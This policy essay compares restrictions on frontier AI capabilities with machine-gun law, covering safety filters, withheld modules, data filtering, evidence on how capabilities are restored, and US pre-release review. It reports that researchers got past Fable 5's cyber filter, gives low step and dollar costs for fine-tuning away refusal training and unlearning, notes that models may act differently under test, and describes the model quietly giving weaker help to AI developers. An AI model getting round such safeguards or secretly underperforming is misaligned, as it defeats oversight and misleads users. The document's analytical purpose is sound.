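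A developer can also try to train the dangerous capability into a separable module. One research technique, gradient routing, reserves part of the network for that capability. The training algorithm adjusts only the reserved weights on examples about dangerous subjects, and only the remaining weights on all other examples. The developer can then delete the reserved part from the public version and keep it for approved users. A simpler alternative is to train the capability last, as a small set of add-on weights that the developer never publishes.

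With gradient routing, one expensive training run produces both versions, and ordinary users should lose little outside the withheld subject. But capabilities may not separate cleanly. A model that understands software well can work out a good deal about attacking it, whichever weights the developer removes. Early experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones. The withheld module is like a conversion device for a gun. A developer would have to guard it closely, because a leaked copy could restore the capability to every public copy of the model it fits.

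The crudest method is to release a smaller or less thoroughly trained model. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2, citing fears that people would use the largest one to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November. This method is simple because developers don't have to define the dangerous capability, but it also makes the model worse at harmless tasks such as translation and tax advice. The equivalent for guns would be to limit their power, whether or not they are automatic.

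### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's two models of June 2026, which have identical weights, show what a filter outside the model can do. Fable 5, the public version, has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building leading AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

The cyber filter works in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second AI model. The filter then combines the results from both to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this system on examples of forbidden exchanges and on new attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out in many steps, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

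In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice. By default, companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, but they can choose to have another model answer instead.

Anthropic measured what the filter holds back by testing Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and comparing it with Opus 4.8. Several of the tests involve exploits, programs that use a weakness in software to make it do what an attacker wants.

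| Test | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a full working exploit for part of the browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards full control of the engine that runs web programs in Chrome | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model found a flaw that let it write to the program's memory, or did better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
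| CyberGym | Known weaknesses that the model reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The models differ most in how often they turn a weakness into a working attack. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8, which frequently gained partial control of the program but rarely completed the exploit. The two were much closer at reproducing known weaknesses. An attacker limited to Opus 4.8 would therefore still have capable help with part of an attack.

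But Opus 4.8 has safeguards too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that they cut its success rate at reproducing known weaknesses from nearly 80 percent to 1 percent. A flagged request therefore goes to a weaker model that also has its own filter. Anthropic suggests that security professionals who do legitimate but risky work apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which gives them fuller use of Opus 4.8.

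Anthropic also ran the ExploitBench tasks with Fable 5's filter on, and the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It flagged them after an average of 27 turns, or steps in the model's work, so the model can get through a fair amount of a task before the filter detects an attack. In another test, an automated attacker tried to get Fable 5 to complete short hacking tasks, starting again or going back a step whenever the filter blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5 percent of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.

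Anthropic expected the filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update it quickly if someone published a general way around it. This measures the difficulty of restoration in time and skill, much as courts counted hours in the M-14 cases. Unlike a gun maker, though, Anthropic can change the filter after someone gets around it. A government order led Anthropic to withdraw the models in June. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when they returned on July 1, Fable 5 had a new filter against the technique that had prompted the order.

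### What the filter costs ordinary users

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was even lower. But the rate may vary widely between users. Anthropic chose to send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist may trigger the filters all day, while someone drafting contracts may never do so.

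The filter withholds substantial help from honest biologists because the same knowledge could help someone design a dangerous virus. When Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and Opus-class models without knowing which model produced each one, they preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80 percent of the time. The company's protein designers also found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design roughly tenfold.

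Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected false alarms to decline. Anthropic says the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. It also says it kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, so the filter "will continue to block some benign or borderline uses".

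In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the trade-off. He argues that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the realistic alternative was using Opus all the time rather than 5 percent of the time. This is a good answer for most customers, who gained a stronger model for most of their work. It is less reassuring for biologists, who mostly got the old model even though the new one was launched as a better scientific tool.

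The filter also affects privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, including business customers' data, for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person looks at it. A semi-automatic rifle requires no such surveillance of its owner, because the restriction is built into the mechanism.

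The most controversial limit applied to people building advanced AI. At first, Anthropic secretly weakened the help Fable 5 gave them. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball calling this "shockingly hostile". By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed the system so that users received either a notice and an answer from an Opus model, or a refusal.

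The Batch still objected to the limit itself, comparing it to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software on Windows. Anthropic's reason is that faster progress elsewhere could produce equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but the limit also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each motive matters. The secrecy was harder to defend. A buyer can see that a rifle has no automatic setting, but a researcher who doesn't know the model's answers were weakened may blame a failed experiment on the wrong cause.

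### Who gets the fuller version

Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. It lifted the cyber filter for these members. It planned a separate programme for selected biology researchers, which would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filter. Approved users therefore get only the capability their work requires, which is a finer distinction than the one between a machine gun and a semi-automatic rifle.

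Anthropic removed some of the outer safeguards from Mythos 5 for approved users, but the model still has its refusal training. It responded safely to 97.09 percent of a broad set of harmful requests, almost the same as Fable 5's 96.94 percent.

Under the 1934 Act's approach, Fable 5 would not count as a civilian version, because its weights contain every capability of Mythos 5. A selective-fire rifle is likewise still a machine gun when its switch is set to semi-automatic. The public release is defensible because customers never receive the weights.

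### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot could not rely on an outside filter for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the weights. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to act on warning signs at a lower level of capability.

Moonshot announced its new Kimi model in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by November 4. According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept general coding. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

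Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which allows an estimate of their effect. On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

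The released model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5 percent, but it was still much better at hacking than Kimi K3. Without filtering, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points, and filtering prevented only about a sixth of that increase.

One likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. A model that can trace how a large program works and find its errors already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the cuts presumably limited the skills added in that training without removing those K3 already had. K3 had already completed a simulated attack on a network in the government tests.

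Moonshot can still say it met its aim, at least by its own measurements. It scored DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, at 85.7 percent. The released model did not beat that score, though the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have. But this standard depends on what competitors have published. If DeepSeek had released a stronger hacking model, Moonshot could have removed less and still met the standard.

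Leaving the hacking data out of K3.1 Pro's training lowered a score from 90.5 to 81, with no natural point at which the model stopped being a hacking tool. Data filtering therefore differs from building a rifle without automatic fire, since a rifle either fires automatically or it doesn't. It is closer to building a machine gun that fires somewhat more slowly, which US law would still class as a machine gun.

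Most ordinary users probably lost little from the cuts. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, just behind the 66.4 percent of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model. A coding score for the unfiltered version would show whether the cuts made the model worse at coding. Defenders are the most likely to notice the cuts, because they need to find and test weaknesses in their own systems. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure older software that gets little attention, and the cuts make its model somewhat worse at that work for everyone.

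Hosted models can combine both methods. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after Fable 5. The two are comparable on many tests, but Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5's filters are also less likely to trigger than those of Fable 5.1. This suggests that a model that is less dangerous to begin with can have a less intrusive filter, which benefits ordinary users.

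### Do the newest models keep the split?

Anthropic kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the version open to all. Organisations can apply for the fuller version, Mythos 5.2, through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. They still need Anthropic's approval, but access is no longer limited to a small group of invited partners.

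OpenAI made a similar division when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. It planned a broad release but reserved the strongest cyber tools for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The model was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability. OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders (ITmedia NEWS, 2026, *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に*). It is less clear whether the same division applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects.

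Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to cyber defenders first, in late October (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*), and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A head start of about two weeks lets defenders find and repair some weaknesses before attackers can use the same model, but it does not by itself remove anything from the version the public later receives. The Act has no equivalent provision giving civilians machine guns after a short delay.

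## How easily can a removed capability be put back into published weights?

The filters around Claude Fable 5 work only because Anthropic keeps the weights. When a developer publishes the weights, as Moonshot decided to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a restriction lasts only until somebody fine-tunes the capability back in. Researchers have measured how much work that takes, mostly on small models and with fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. It takes very little if the developer only suppressed the capability, and usually more if the model never learned it, though even then the computing can cost less than $100.

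### Why suppressed capabilities come back

Researchers measure fine-tuning in steps and tokens. In each step, the training algorithm processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. A token is a word or part of a word, so the number of tokens measures how much text the model has trained on.

A model acquires its capabilities from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training and unlearning come afterwards and change the model much less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research describing these changes as a "wrapper" around capabilities that stay in place. Further fine-tuning can get past the wrapper with few examples because the knowledge underneath is intact. Anyone who has the weights and can fine-tune a model can therefore undo refusal training cheaply.

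Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so it ought to last longer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why it often doesn't. When a model processes text, it produces patterns of internal activity, some much stronger than others. Existing unlearning methods mainly change the strongest patterns and leave the weaker ones almost as they were, and retraining quickly reverses the changes to the strong patterns. A method that targeted the weaker patterns was more resistant to retraining. But *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of unlearning methods, found that the knowledge came back after enough training whichever method was used, and that the methods differed only in how long this took.

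A model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge to recover. Fine-tuning has to teach it the facts and how they relate, which generally takes more text, and the text has to contain the missing knowledge.

### How long does unlearning last?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They used each method to suppress biology knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, then tried to restore it. They measured the knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

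The original model scored 70 percent. After unlearning, the eight versions scored between 24 and 32 percent, close to guessing. After the most effective attack on the model's internals, seven of them scored between 57 and 71 percent. The eighth reached only 36 percent, but unlearning had damaged it so badly that it struggled to write fluently. According to Che and colleagues, 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo leading unlearning methods.

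*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that inventors of unlearning methods often report models that withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A developer's estimate of how long its safeguard will last therefore deserves about as much trust as a gun maker's estimate of how hard its rifle is to convert.

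### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a capability stays absent longer when a model never learned it than when it was removed after training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used the full text for one model and versions with documents about biological threats removed for the others.

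The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for terms on a list drawn from 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90 percent of the total. A small AI classifier could then check whether the flagged documents were actually about dangerous subjects. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

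The researchers tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, which cut about 8 percent of the text in the main stage of training and 9 percent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed about 5 percent.

Both versions discarded a lot of harmless material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier was set to catch 98 percent of the dangerous documents, only 44 percent of what it flagged was dangerous. But O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability when they tested the models on common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

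The researchers tested for the removed knowledge with questions about sensitive but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version.

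For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. They also tried combining it with training against simulated attacks. Before any tampering, these defences worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The models differed once the researchers fine-tuned them on papers about sensitive biology. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models with the other defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models either, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking. A hospital or firm that adapts a suppressed model to its own work could therefore remove the protection without knowing it.

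### Information in front of the model

Even without further training, a model can use a fact that was filtered out of its training data if someone supplies that fact along with the question.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when they were given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking helped because it made the models worse at using such text, and a model with both defences resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents.

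How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can supply the dangerous information, a person could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact in a short summary, but a harder task may require finding twenty papers, noticing that two disagree and working out which is right. Human experts are better at this kind of search than beginners, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that models with expert knowledge may likewise be better at it than models without. If so, filtering would still hinder an attacker who can get the papers but lacks expertise, although nobody appears to have tested this directly on large models.

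The experiment has other limits. The models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, and the researchers did not train them to hold conversations. The questions measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour. Other researchers who removed abusive text from training data did not get models that reliably resisted abuse.

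Hacking may fall between the two. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate knowledge of how to attack software from knowledge of how to defend it, and the small drop in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score suggests that separating them is difficult.

### What have later tests found?

Most later experiments found filtering harder to undo than unlearning, but the size of the difference varied. The experiments used different subjects, models and measures of recovery, so the ratios within each experiment are more informative than comparisons of token counts between experiments.

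Shilov and colleagues used different methods to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, the model needed 13 million tokens of fine-tuning to match a model trained on all the data. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 million tokens with the weaker filter and 92 million with the stricter one. A model trained with a form of gradient routing also needed 92 million after its biology module was deleted.

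*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) tested a similar method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module again protected against relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. It also worked better when the researchers had labelled only some of the sensitive text, which is realistic given how many documents a developer has to sort. But their attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability.

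*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports less favourable results for the kind of filtering used in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing whole documents from the training data made the knowledge only 1.5 times as hard to restore as unlearning did, while removing individual medical words and phrases made it 13 times as hard. Medical facts appear in all kinds of documents, so a filter that judges whole documents will miss many of them. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little in *Deep Ignorance*, which may be one reason their filter lasted longer.

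In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during the original training. Every 50 steps, they used some of the removed medical documents to push the model away from learning medicine. A model with about 1 billion parameters, trained with filtering alone, needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, and lost little general ability. That ratio grew with model size, from about three in the smallest model.

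Glarou and Jaggi trained the larger model on roughly 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo the suppression with only about one ten-thousandth as much text. By the end of the attack, the suppressed model had learned to predict medical writing, but it still did worse than the filtered model on tests of medical questions.

The most worrying results come from protein models, which learn from biological sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of virus proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12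 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and cost $47 to $79.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the price of attacking the *Deep Ignorance* models. O'Brien and colleagues had needed about 17 hours on two chips for four fine-tuning runs, so one of the more demanding runs would use close to ten chip-hours and cost about $50.

Filtering is still useful despite these findings. In a July 2026 consensus document from a scientific meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. However, it can be too weak for the most dangerous capabilities.

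### Would these models count as "readily restored"?

Courts interpreting "readily restored" considered time, ease, skill and equipment. They held that guns needing two, six or eight hours of work could be readily restored. The same factors can be applied to three hypothetical open-weight models of similar size: one with only refusal training, one with unlearning and one trained on filtered data.

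| Model | Fine-tuning needed | Computing cost | Source of the estimate | Readily restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | A few hundred steps at most | Negligible | Maiwald and colleagues | Yes |
| Unlearning | As few as 16 steps | Negligible | Che and colleagues for the steps, Maiwald and colleagues for the cost | Yes |
| Filtered data | About 10,000 steps | About $50 | O'Brien and colleagues for the steps, Maiwald and colleagues for the cost | Probably, if suitable data is available |

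Undoing refusal training or unlearning takes less time than restoring the rifles that courts found "readily" restorable, and the computing costs almost nothing. A developer could hardly argue that either safeguard had moved a model into a different legal class.

The filtered model is a closer case. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant after 10,000 training steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that many steps as enough to recover the lost performance. The disagreement matters little in practice, since a few thousand more steps would cost only a few dollars more.

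Ten chip-hours is about five hours on two chips, well within the range of times that courts accepted. It is also much easier than a gunsmith's five hours of work in a machine shop, because a fine-tuning run can continue unattended.

*Skill* is a bigger barrier, because many people don't know how to fine-tune a model. But it protects a filtered model hardly any better than an unlearned one. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 fine-tuning steps almost certainly has the expertise and computing to run many more. The number of steps needed to restore the capability therefore exaggerates the difference in protection between the two models against anyone able to start.

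*Equipment* is a weak barrier too, at least for models of this size. The need for a machine shop did not change the result in the Eighth Circuit's case. An attacker does not have to own the equivalent equipment for AI, because computing companies rent suitable chips by the hour.

The courts' list has no obvious place for data, which may be the largest expense. The $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack with the same collection of papers they had used to build the filter, which is nearly ideal material for an attacker. The collection's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and on related data sets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

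*Distance Is Not Enough* supports the idea that data can be a bottleneck. Its attacks on unlearned models worked well with the forgotten examples and much less well with indirect substitutes. But this barrier disappears when the data is public, as most protein sequences are. Two models with equally good filters could therefore fall into different classes if the filtered-out data is on the internet for only one of them.

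A sensible rule would consider how hard the missing training data is to obtain. A filtered model would then count as "readily restored" if the data is easy to download, but might not if experts would have to write it. This reading ignores the literal meaning of "restored", since a filtered model never learned the capability in the first place.

### How much recovery is enough?

Most of these experiments measure how much work it takes to match a model that never lost the capability. The Ninth Circuit rejected the equivalent standard for Brown's rifle, requiring only that it fire automatically.

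A model can likewise be dangerous without being as good as the unfiltered version. If a partly restored model could already give an attacker serious help, the published figures for the effort of restoring a capability overstate the protection. They could also understate it, because answering questions about sensitive biology is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure. Maiwald and colleagues warn that no benchmark yet connects their protein models' scores with the risk of real harm. An examiner can hear a rifle fire twice on one trigger pull, but there is no comparably clear sign that a model has become dangerous again.

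### Costs that keep changing

Restoring a model can become cheaper over time even if its weights are unchanged, whereas the work needed to convert a particular rifle stays roughly the same. Maiwald and colleagues based their $50 estimate on renting each chip for $5 an hour. If that price halved, the same attack would cost $25, and more efficient training would reduce the cost further. A model could therefore pass a restoration-cost test at release and fail it a few years later.

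Larger models need more computing for each token, so fine-tuning them costs more. Fine-tuning one of DeepSeek's models reportedly cost about $10,000, about 200 times the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. That price would deter a curious teenager, but not a criminal group or a government.

It is less clear whether larger models also need more text to recover a removed capability. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger protein models learned faster at each step but had more to recover, so they needed more tokens overall. Glarou and Jaggi found that larger models needed slightly fewer tokens than smaller ones after filtering alone, but many more after filtering plus suppression. A result from a model with 1 billion parameters may not hold for one a thousand times larger.

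If another developer publishes a stronger model that already contains most of the missing knowledge, an attacker can also fine-tune that model instead, or use it as it is. The filter on the first model would then no longer prevent much harm, even though that model would be no easier to restore than before. A stronger model may also extract more useful information from documents in its prompt, without any fine-tuning.

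A rule could solve some of this by defining a specific attack instead of using the word "readily". It might specify a budget of $10,000, a small team with fine-tuning experience, all publicly available data and a month of work, and limit what the model could do afterwards. Regulators would need to revise the figures regularly as computing became cheaper, and each revision could only protect against models not yet published.

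## Who checks a reduced AI model before its release?

If a rule sets a fine-tuning budget and a limit on danger, someone has to run the fine-tuning attack and judge the result before the weights are released. For most models, the developer still does this. The US and the European Union have also started checking models, but the American scheme excludes open-weight models and its rules are secret.

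### How a capability evaluation works

Testers choose a capability, such as breaking into a computer network, and decide what level of it would be too dangerous to release. They can't test a model by letting it attack a real hospital, so they write substitute tasks, such as attacking a practice network or answering questions about laboratory work. They give the model suitable tools, let it try each task several times and count the successes.

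A high score is good evidence that the model can do the tasks, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't. The testers may have worded the instructions badly, left out a useful tool or stopped too early. Refusals can also hide an ability unless the testers use a version without refusal training, such as Anthropic's. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Testers can miss a dangerous capability if they make too few attempts. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2 percent of attempts, each independent. Testers who try ten times have an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of at least one. Even 50 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level.

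Test-firing a rifle is much simpler than testing a model, whose results depend on how the examiner words a request. A rifle in working order that fires one shot per trigger pull today will do the same tomorrow. The examiner can also take the rifle apart to see how it might be converted to automatic fire, whereas researchers cannot yet inspect a model's weights and list everything the model could do.

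### Testing a model after fine-tuning

An evaluation of a hosted model covers roughly what its users will get, but an attacker can change an open-weight model after the developer publishes it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore treats a passing result as weak evidence about altered copies, which nobody has to test before use. Moonshot's reported hacking score of 81 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, applies to the model as released, and fine-tuning might raise it.

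Honest users can cause the same problem by accident. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, that standard evaluations often miss the change.

A developer can deal with part of this by fine-tuning a copy of its own model towards the dangerous capability, as an attacker would, and then evaluating that copy. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, its researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

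The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" on its own danger scale. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is better evidence than an ordinary low score, because few attackers have OpenAI's staff, computers and training methods. A test that assumed an average user would be too lenient because, as Tse and colleagues note, one person who strips a model's safeguards can pass the altered version to many others, so only the first attacker needs the skill. But the test could not cover fine-tuning methods invented after August 2025, and people can still apply those to the released weights. OpenAI also judged the danger partly by what other developers had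 already published, a standard with the same weakness as Moonshot's later one for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Developers' own policies

Many developers have promised to evaluate their models and act on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. Their common elements include thresholds at which a capability would pose a severe risk, security for model weights, limits on use and conditions for halting a release.

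These policies bind only the companies that write them. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous. Outsiders also could not verify that a company had followed its policy or that the policy worked. Meta had recently released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

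### The US framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The process measures cyber capability, so it would not test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

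The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

The framework was due on August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House briefed companies on it three days later but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. They told reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the company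 would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more relevant to what the public will receive.

The framework excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release. It therefore covers only models that their developers can still patch or withdraw. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, open-weight models need review more, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A closed model may still deserve attention first if it is the most capable one available, but the exclusion applies regardless of capability. An American developer could publish the weights of an equally capable model without review.

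### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order. On June 12, it received an export-control directive from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred access by any foreign national, anywhere in the world, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

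The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's filter and used the model to find software weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same weaknesses, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the technique did not unlock any of the capability that set Mythos 5 apart.

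This dispute was about what counts as restoring a removed capability. Anthropic compared the result with what people could already get from other models. The government has not published its test, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials disagreed about the facts or considered any way around the filter unacceptable.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter of June 30, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*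 (2026), and Anthropic restored public access the next day. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a much vaguer standard than a test score.

Before the launch, US officials had also worked with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to test Fable 5's safeguards. Together they had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. This testing did not give Anthropic a decision that it could still rely on three days after release.

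### Is this a licensing system?

The order disclaims licensing, but OpenAI soon acted as though it needed permission. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so under pressure from the administration and objected to making such limits the default, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on about July 8.

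Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in August that these events add up to licensing in practice, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but the action against Anthropic made it risky for other companies to refuse a request. Conner (2026) returned to the argument in October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He points out that outsiders still do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it or whether it lets developers share models with foreign governments.

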